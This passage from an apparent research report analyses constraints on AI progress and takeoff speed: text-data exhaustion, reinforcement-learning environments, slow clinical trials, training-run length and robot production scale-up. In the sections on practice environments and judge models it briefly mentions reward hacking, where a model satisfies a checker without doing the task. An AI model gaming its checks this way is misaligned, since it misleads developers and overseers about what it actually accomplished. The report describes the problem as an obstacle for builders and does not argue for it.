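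Villalobos and colleagues estimated the supply of text from the size of Google's index, which holds about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once developers have removed duplicates. But developers can train a model on the same text more than once, and the researchers treated this as multiplying the supply by up to five. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which grows by at most 10% a year.

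The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens and the text would run out in about 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how much companies overtrain their models. They often train a small model on more text than the usual rule calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. If they overtrained by a factor of five, the text would run out in 2027, and a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025.

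The same group had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised this after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss. These findings made the estimated supply 10 to 25 times larger but moved the date by only four years, because demand grows so fast. Even a tenfold error in the supply estimate would shift the date by less than three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens, close to the group's 2022 figure, and by that count leading models are already trained on nearly all of it.

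After the text ran out, developers could still make progress by enlarging their models while the amount of text stayed the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to 2 more orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off, which is half the orders of magnitude in Davidson's gap.

### Getting more from the same text

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four readings. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which summarizes earlier experiments, gains remain worthwhile up to about 16 readings and end at about 40. The 2028 forecast already accounts for rereading, so rereading adds little time beyond that date.

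Developers can get more from the same data by discouraging the model from memorizing it (*regularization*) and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (*ensembling*). *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that both methods keep helping well past the point where a model trained in the ordinary way starts to memorize. Both require more compute, and sometimes more time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that the best possible recipe can require too many sequential training steps to be practical under a tight deadline.

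Another option is *synthetic data*, material that an AI produces for training. In the simplest version, a model rephrases existing documents in a different style. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes a study of more than a thousand small models. The best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text, but models trained on rephrased text alone did worse than those trained on natural text. In another study, synthetic mathematics text stopped helping at around 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of the estimated stock of human text.

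More elaborate methods do better. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a text generator trained to suit the particular model that would learn from its output. That model scored 4.1 percentage points higher than one trained repeatedly on the original text, and it kept most of that advantage after later training. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that rewriting still helps when developers also use ensembling, so the gains from the two methods are at least partly separate.

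Models can learn more from a fixed body of text than ordinary training gets out of it, but it is uncertain whether this holds for leading models, because the models in these experiments were far smaller. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* used at most 3 billion tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the estimated stock. Training models on the output of earlier models also risks *model collapse*, in which errors build up over generations. To counter this, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), suggest spending extra compute to improve a model's output, by letting it search or think for longer, before training the next model on it.

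Pictures and video could add to the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a video frame conveys less meaning than a paragraph, and developers would need new techniques for models to learn much from video.

The most valuable remedy would be algorithms that need less data. Such learning is possible, because people learn to do their jobs without reading trillions of words. Researchers disagree about how much past progress has been of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two opposing views. One is that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck. The other, from the researcher Beren Millidge,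 is that most algorithmic progress has been progress in the data. If Millidge is right, Davidson's model already implicitly counts better data as part of software growth, and that growth could slow if better data became hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gave a one-time boost, but that developers can keep producing more practice tasks.

### Learning from answers a computer can check

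Reinforcement learning does not depend on human examples. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a model can write a thousand solutions, learn from the correct ones, and then attempt harder problems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, through *self-play*. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest the better moves directly. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

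Computers can now check work in mathematics and programming, much as they can tell who won a board game. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and programmers can test code by running it. These are also the fields where AI has advanced most visibly. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI also moved Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

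This kind of training is limited by a shortage of practice tasks. Each task needs an *environment*, meaning software in which the AI can act, and a checker that scores the result. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* says that tests of AI agents usually contain a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, enough to measure a model but far too few to train one. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. Mathematics and coding environments came first, and those for office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, are now growing quickly. Builders struggle to add tasks without losing quality and to deal with *reward hacking*, where a model satisfies the checker without doing the task.

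Money can ease this shortage much more than the shortage of internet text. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. AI can also help build environments, so the supply for office work on a computer may grow about as fast as developers are willing to pay for it.

### Where feedback is slow, noisy or costly

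A training environment is limited by how well it can check a model's answers, and for many tasks nobody knows how to build a good checker. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect that advances may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world. A model can propose a thousand drug targets in an hour, but it cannot learn which were right until someone tests them. Simulation can't replace these tests, because no one can simulate a new organism accurately enough.

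Feedback in management is noisy as well as slow. Suppose a new way of running projects raises their chance of success from 50% to 55%. By the standard formula for sample sizes, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,600 projects run each way. A coding model can get 1,600 test results in minutes, but most firms never run that many comparable projects, and the market would have changed by the time they did.

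Robotics has a shortage of training examples as well as slow feedback. The web contains no record of hand movements and grip forces comparable to its record of language, so developers have to collect one. By Villalobos and colleagues' conversion, a second of video equals about 30 tokens. A robot recording video eight hours a day would collect about 300 million tokens a year, so matching the stock of web text would take about a million robots working for a year. Much of what they recorded would be repetitive. Robots can practice in simulation instead, which requires only compute, but simulators imperfectly reproduce how real objects slip, bend and break.

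Skills also transfer poorly from one physical task to another. In the fastest scenario for 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work but still largely lags behind them at physical work, which the report attributes to this poor transfer. The shortage of robot data could delay AGI as well as robots, since AGI would have to learn the mental side of physical jobs such as plumbing.

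Training a second model as the judge could extend reinforcement learning to such tasks. This could work wherever judging a result is easier than producing it, as is often the case for an essay or a business plan. In February 2026, the same report called the approach largely theoretical. A flawed judge would also invite reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well.

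AI research is only partly checkable. An AI can change a training program, run it, and see whether the new version learns faster. But large experiments cost much more than small ones, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work such as making models cheaper to run more than the design of new architectures. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both.

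### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI learns checkable tasks much faster than others, it could become excellent at improving AI while remaining mediocre at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which produce economic value. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capabilities help to improve the algorithms further. Algorithmic progress could therefore enter a self-sustaining acceleration without economic growth speeding up as well. The paper's rough calculation suggests that AI has not yet reached the threshold for such an acceleration.

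Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of the improvement in algorithms passes through to them. Call the *pass-through* the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The *superelasticity* is the percentage by which the pass-through itself changes as a result of that same 1%. If it is negative, each further improvement in algorithms does less for broad capabilities than the one before. With computing power held fixed, broad capabilities accelerate only if

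strength of the research loop + superelasticity > 1

The strength of the research loop is the percentage by which the pace of new discoveries rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the strength is above 1, the efficiency of algorithms grows at an increasing rate.

Suppose the loop's strength is 1.25. Algorithms start out improving by 2% a week, close to the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use. Each 1% adds 0.4% to broad capabilities, which therefore grow by 0.8% a week. After about two years, algorithms are 16 times as efficient and are improving by 4% a week. Broad capabilities could by then be growing faster or slower than at the start:

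| Superelasticity | Sum in the condition | Gain in broad capabilities from a 1% better algorithm | Weekly growth of broad capabilities (0.8% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| −0.1 | 1.15 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

In the bottom row, AI research is moving twice as fast as before and broad capabilities half as fast. If the pass-through kept falling at that rate, better algorithms alone could never raise broad capabilities more than about 2.2-fold. This might happen if existing methods were enough to surpass people at optimizing algorithms, while progress in other skills had to wait for data.

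However, Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity of AI capabilities is close to zero. They have no direct estimate, so they rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has risen by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. If better algorithms act like additional compute, the pass-through from algorithms should be constant too. Other research casts some doubt on that assumption by suggesting that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones.

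The index is also a weak guide to broad capabilities. Benchmarks need answers that somebody can score, so they contain a lot of mathematics, coding and factual questions, and very little management or plumbing. A model's score could keep rising at the usual rate while its usefulness in messier work fell further behind. So the best guess of zero does not rule out a narrow acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues think is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

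### Whether narrow progress stays narrow

The paper acknowledges that dividing capabilities into two kinds is a strong simplification. Narrow progress could spread if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to others, and there is some sign that they do. Barber and Denain cite the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks develop strategies resembling reasoning without being taught them directly. Habits such as breaking a problem into steps and going back over a mistake are useful almost anywhere.

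Laboratories pay for training environments such as simulated spreadsheets and sales software, which suggests that practice at mathematics and coding is not enough to make a model good at office work. Partial transfer would still matter a great deal, because a model that reasons well may need far fewer examples of each new job. Nobody has yet measured how many fewer across the economy, and Chan and colleagues treat how far the benefits of this kind of training extend as the key question about data.

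Using AI more widely could also generate the missing data. Capable AI earns money, which pays for more data, and it could learn from every task it attempts for a customer. Genewein and colleagues expect interactions with millions or billions of users to be a valuable source. But conversations show whether users liked the advice much more often than whether it worked. Better records of success, such as sales, repairs or patients' recoveries, belong to firms and hospitals. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would use private messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because rival companies hold them. Similar difficulties apply to these records of success. AI also has to be useful enough for people to adopt it before it can learn from doing the work, so deployment will help most with tasks AI can already nearly do.

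Alternatively, AI research could solve the problem itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while pursuing better benchmark scores, might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning on the job. Broad capabilities would then catch up quickly, and the superelasticity would turn positive for a time. Such a discovery may be hard to automate, because quick experiments on existing benchmarks would reward many small improvements before they rewarded a new way of learning.

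Even a very efficient learner would need evidence about the world. Genewein and colleagues think that a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it written before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity by reasoning. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that AI trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts until it can form new ones from raw observations and test them against reality. AI's mathematical discoveries do not show whether it can go beyond human concepts, because they answer questions that people had already defined.

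### How a shortage would affect arrival and takeoff

In Davidson's model, takeoff runs from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI. A data shortage delays the start of takeoff if it begins to matter before that point, and makes takeoff longer if it begins to matter afterward. The second case seems more likely, because AI first learns the tasks with plentiful text and quick feedback, leaving those with poor data for later.

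A data shortage also delays AGI, which by definition has the broad capabilities as well as the narrow ones. AI therefore becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming early, but AGI arrives late. A slow capability takeoff cannot follow an early AGI, because that takeoff ends when AGI arrives. Across possible futures, the shortage reinforces the pattern in the compute-based forecasts by making AGI later and takeoff longer. If AGI arrives early, the shortage must have been mild or someone must have overcome it, so the argument for a fast takeoff still holds. But we cannot infer from impressive early AI that AGI will arrive soon.

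Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving left open whether data would make takeoff slower or faster. A data shortage could make it faster if it ended suddenly. During the shortage, developers would keep accumulating chips, but larger training runs would achieve little. If someone then found a way to learn ten times as much from the same data, the usual rule for balancing data and compute implies that training runs 100 times larger would become worthwhile. Developers who already owned enough chips could cross two orders of magnitude of a four-order-of-magnitude gap in training compute in the time a few training runs take.

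Most people who have studied the question expect data to slow progress without stopping it. Genewein and colleagues think it may be a friction rather than a fundamental barrier. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that insufficient data would stall the growth of AI systems at 10%. Five of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees named data as a limit on automating AI research, compared with 11 who named compute. These opinions mostly concern AI research and the growth of language models, where the remedies for a data shortage are strongest. For work done on a computer, practice environments could plausibly supply the missing data within a few years. The outlook is worse for tasks whose results appear only in a laboratory, a workplace or a patient, because data can accumulate no faster than people and machines can run the trials.

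## Experiments and trials that take calendar time

Some work takes a minimum amount of time however much money, equipment or intelligence goes into it. Cells need time to divide, and to learn whether a drug prevents strokes, doctors have to give it to people and wait years to count the strokes. This limit differs from a shortage of chips or practice tasks, which a company can fix by buying more.

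A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how long a trial can take even when the AI works in seconds. About 106,000 women joined between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists used AI to help read half of the scans and read the other half in the usual way. The researchers wanted to know how many cancers would appear between one screening and the next, so they had to follow each woman for two years. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. They found 12% fewer of these cancers in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

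### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being accelerated, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job gets done only about 65% faster. Even if k is infinite, the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.67 here. The arithmetic is the same as for the trip with one instantaneous leg, and it matches the weak-link formula at an elasticity of 0.5, with shares of time as the weights.

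Drug development is the standard example. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, puts the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline at 7 to 8 years. Suppose that finding the candidate and testing it in the laboratory takes another 5 years, for a total of about 12.5. The law then gives these results:

| What gets faster | Years from start to approval | Speedup |
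|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 | 1 |
| Work before the pipeline, tenfold | 8 | 1.6 |
| Work before the pipeline, without limit | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Work before the pipeline, tenfold, and the pipeline, twofold | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Work before the pipeline, tenfold, and the pipeline cut to one year | 1.5 | 8.3 |

An AI that designed perfect molecules instantly would not even halve the total time unless trials and approval also became faster.

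The ceiling applies to each drug separately, so it doesn't limit how many drugs can be tested at once. If AI produced a hundred times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all together, approvals would become a hundred times more frequent after the first wait of 7 or 8 years. The number of drugs in trials depends on money, staff and willing patients, all of which are scarce.

### Amodei's compressed century

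The best-known attempt to estimate how far AI could speed up science despite such delays is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and he asks what would limit it. More intelligence may add little to a research project that lacks something else it needs, just as more pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. He calls the gain from adding more intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence".

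Amodei lists five things that could keep these returns low: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The economist Benjamin Jones later modeled the idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The first two play much the same roles as p and k in Amdahl's law.

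In biology, Amodei thinks the returns are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

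The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years running experiments to learn what the system did. But AI may already be making discoveries of this kind. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Turning it into a treatment would still take years of laboratory work and trials.

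Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He is skeptical because each experiment takes a certain amount of time, and researchers must repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot work out by reasoning. Beyond that minimum delay, much of the work can happen in parallel.

He has held this position since, but has become more worried about the approval system. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that clinical trials would go much faster than we are used to, "but not infinitely fast". He noted that it took a year and a half to get COVID vaccines to everyone, and that the polio vaccine has still not reached some remote places after 50 years. By June he was warning that AI would overload the approval system unless governments reformed it.

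In November 2026, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. As Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports, Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called such a timeline impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Pharmaceutical executives have also objected that AI cannot bypass lengthy trials and approvals, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

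The new prediction is bolder than the old one. In 2024, Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, and he expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be hard to reverse. The new prediction's decade has already started. Drugs currently take 7 to 8 years to go from entering the pipeline to approval, so a drug would have to enter by about 2029 to be approved by late 2036. That leaves two or three years to discover cures for four of the hardest groups of diseases, with no time for a second attempt. The prediction therefore requires much shorter trials as well as better drugs.

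### Whether better drugs mean faster trials

Amodei expects better drugs to shorten the trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. When something works very well, approval is quicker. The COVID vaccines took nine months, and he thinks they could have taken about two. His forecast assumes delays of around a year per drug and a few attempts at each problem.

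Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. (She attributes to Amodei a remark that trials will take one year, but in the published transcript the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, proposes that figure. It is close to what Amodei wrote in 2024.) About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail. AI could reduce that share, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, ship vials and wait for the disease to take its course.

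Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them predict so well which drugs will work that 84% of the final, large trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Even with such reliable predictions, osteoporosis drugs are slow to develop because fractures are rare and unpredictable. A final trial therefore needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

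The example shows that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial, but it doesn't cover the much stronger drugs Amodei has in mind. A trial of this kind ends when enough fractures have occurred to reveal a difference between the groups. By the standard formula, the trial needs about 250 fractures if the drug cuts the fracture rate by 30%, but only about 22 if the drug cuts it by 70%. With the same number of participants, the stronger drug's trial would take roughly a ninth as long, so it could take about six months instead of four years.

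A trial that produced a statistical result in six months would still miss side effects that appear only after years of use, and some drugs take longer than six months to work. Trials for slow diseases take a long time however strong the drug is. A treatment that prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds could work perfectly and still show no benefit for a decade or more, because few untreated people would fall ill in that time. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for diseases that progress quickly, such as infections and aggressive cancers, and weakest for aging and dementia.

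### Fewer rounds, parallel tests and substitutes

Even if no one can shorten an experiment, AI could help by choosing better experiments. Suppose researchers usually need three successive five-year trials, each correcting the mistakes of the one before. An AI that got the treatment right the first time would save ten years. This is probably AI's most dependable contribution, because it requires no change in biology or law. But it requires good predictions about people, and Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals. Small early trials could supply human data, but those trials take time too.

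Laboratories can also spend money to save time by running experiments in parallel. A laboratory looking for the best of 1,000 molecules could test them all at once instead of narrowing them down over many rounds. This works when researchers can list the possibilities in advance. But if each result determines which of ten experiments should come next, covering every path takes about 1,000 experiments for three rounds and about ten billion for ten rounds. Parallel testing can therefore replace a few rounds of learning, but not many.

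In automated laboratories, robots carry out experiments that software has chosen. The robots can work through the night and handle many samples at once, and the software can plan the next round as soon as the results arrive. But if a round takes two weeks and the cells need one of those weeks to grow, the laboratory could complete only twice as many rounds a year, even if everything else were instant. The gain is larger for chemical reactions that take minutes, where most of the delay comes from people preparing samples and deciding what to do next.

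A sufficiently accurate simulation would avoid the wait altogether. Amodei hopes that AI can soon replace some animal tests of toxicity, choose doses more precisely and supply synthetic control groups, which are predictions of how untreated patients would have fared. But someone has to check a simulation against reality before relying on it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should require tests against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Researchers could do much of this checking quickly for toxicity, where decades of records exist. A new kind of therapy would have no such records, so they would have to run the trial the simulation was meant to replace.

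The remaining option is to measure something that changes sooner. A *surrogate endpoint* is a biological sign, such as bone density or the size of a tumor, that reliably predicts what patients care about. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumors. About 92% of American approvals for blood cancers rest on surrogates, versus about half for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The same study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7% to 23%, so shorter trials would also lead to more trials.

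Surrogates can save years per trial, but researchers first have to show that the surrogate predicts the outcome. It took 12 years to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures. According to Teslo, the delay came from business and regulatory obstacles rather than the science. The trial data was scattered among companies, nobody had much incentive to pay for a measure that every competitor could use, and the approval process was long and unclear. AI could analyze the combined data in days, but it cannot make companies share it. For aging, few of the long trials needed to validate a surrogate exist.

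### Delays set by nature and by rules

AI would affect these delays differently because they have different causes. Biology limits how fast cells grow and diseases progress, so AI can only find ways around those delays, such as a better surrogate (an early measurement that predicts the final outcome). Rules require reviews and certain tests, and a government could change those rules in a year or leave them in place for decades. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals is mainly an organizational task, and AI can help directly by matching patients to trials and drafting the paperwork.

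Nobody has a good breakdown of the 7 to 8 years into these parts. Amodei attributes some of that time to regulators' assumption that drugs usually fail, and if he is right about the COVID vaccines, about seven of their nine months were avoidable. But the vaccines are a favorable case, because they worked very well and the pandemic quickly produced enough infections to show it. In osteoporosis trials, most of the three to five years is spent waiting for fractures, and removing regulations would not shorten that wait. Teslo reports that Australian sites can begin early trials about twice as fast as American ones because they notify the regulator instead of seeking its permission, although this figure comes from informal interviews and covers only the start of a trial.

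The two kinds of delay are also hard to separate, because many rules make people wait for evidence that accumulates slowly. A rule that requires two years of safety data wastes two years if the drug is harmless, but nobody knows at the start whether it is. If simulations became reliable, such rules would only cause delay, and regulators would need a way to tell when that had happened.

### Training runs and chips

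Chan and colleagues identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as probably the most important time-consuming step in AI research, but say there is no direct evidence of how much they would limit AI progress. Training takes time because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the one before. More chips can process more examples per adjustment, but only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten the sequence of adjustments, as Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

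If developers released a new model every six months and spent three of those months on the training run, automating everything else would at most double the pace of releases. Long training runs would become a bigger problem as research sped up. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all AI research and nothing else got in the way, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, so by the end of a three-month run, the methods it used would be behind by more than two years' worth.

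Developers could respond by training for less time. On the same chips, cutting a run from 100 days to 10 gives up one order of magnitude of compute, a quarter of Davidson's effective FLOP gap. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms double training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, algorithmic progress makes up an order of magnitude in about 15 months, and at ten times the rate in about six weeks. The faster research goes, the less developers lose by keeping runs short. They can also keep improving a model after its main training run without starting again. Training runs are therefore much easier to shorten than clinical trials, although how far these methods can go is uncertain.

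Trammell is more concerned about how many AI researchers could usefully work at once. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. A million AI researchers would have the same difficulty, and would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. He calls the tools that let more of them work in parallel *parallelization technology*, such as accurate simulators and software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

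In Trammell's model, if this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion in AI progress still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if it improves slowly enough, progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly, but that may be a one-time gain. Nobody has measured how quickly the technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when additional agents stop helping.

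Chip research is slower than algorithm research because a new chip has to be manufactured before anyone can use it. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately. Engineers can simulate a circuit accurately before making it, so AI could shorten design considerably. But new materials and manufacturing processes need trial production, and each round has to finish before engineers can learn from it. Davidson's simulations may therefore overestimate hardware progress in a takeoff of only a few years.

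These delays matter more the shorter the takeoff would otherwise be. Davidson's median takeoff of three years is long enough for twelve consecutive three-month training runs, which could cross his gap of 4 orders of magnitude if each used about twice the effective compute of the one before. A one-year takeoff is long enough for only four, and each would need ten times the effective compute of the one before. Training time is therefore a weak argument against a takeoff of several years, but a stronger one against a takeoff of several months. Medicine takes much longer. At the current pace, a drug that entered the regulatory pipeline at the start of a three-year takeoff would still be four or five years from approval when AI became able to do every cognitive task.

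## Robots, factories and energy

Once developers have trained an AI, they can run as many copies of it as their chips allow, but each robot needs its own motors, gears, batteries and sensors, and somebody has to build the factories that make and assemble those parts. Even an AI that could do all the world's mental work would leave most physical work to people until manufacturers had built enough machines to take it over.

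AGI would at least be able to control such machines, because by definition it can do the mental side of physical jobs. Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even an AI defined only by its ability to do every remote job would have this skill, because remote work such as mechanical engineering and animation requires spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. Binder doesn't think hardware is the obstacle either. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work if it has a competent operator.

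Robot makers have had more trouble with hardware than this suggests. Tesla has begun producing its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). But Elon Musk now expects the first deliveries to customers only in late 2027, because the hands, durability and AI all need more work (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Many jobs need only simple grippers, but the durability problem is harder to avoid. Engineers usually find out how long a joint lasts by wearing it out, which takes time.

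### Where robot production stands

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, with no superintelligent AI in charge and no robots building robots. Their starting point is an estimate of current output:

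| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The size of that base is also uncertain. The research firm Omdia estimated 13,000 humanoids for 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), while its rival IDC counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026).

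Growth has stayed fast since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and projects more than 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 figure. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports other counts for that half-year, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of over 40,000. When output doubles every six to nine months, a twofold difference between counts shifts a forecast by less than a year.

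How the robots are used matters more. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Demand from firms that want robots for ordinary work is not yet large.

### What a surge in demand could do

To estimate how manufacturers would respond to such demand, Denain and Rivière looked at how much faster output grew when wars suddenly raised demand for complex goods:

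| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
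| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

By one estimate, a surge in demand multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes the largest response, in rubber, and the smallest, in drones, so it understates the uncertainty.

They then suppose the surge comes at the end of 2027, when they expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year and its growth to have slowed to a doubling every nine months. That pace equals 2.5-fold growth a year, which the wartime ratios raise to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years at those rates would multiply output by about 40 to 170, which gives their range of roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

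It is hard to say whether wartime production overstates how fast robot production could grow. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, and no buyer of robots has that power. But a machine that could do most manual jobs might be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, and demand for it would not end when a war did.

### Factories and gearboxes

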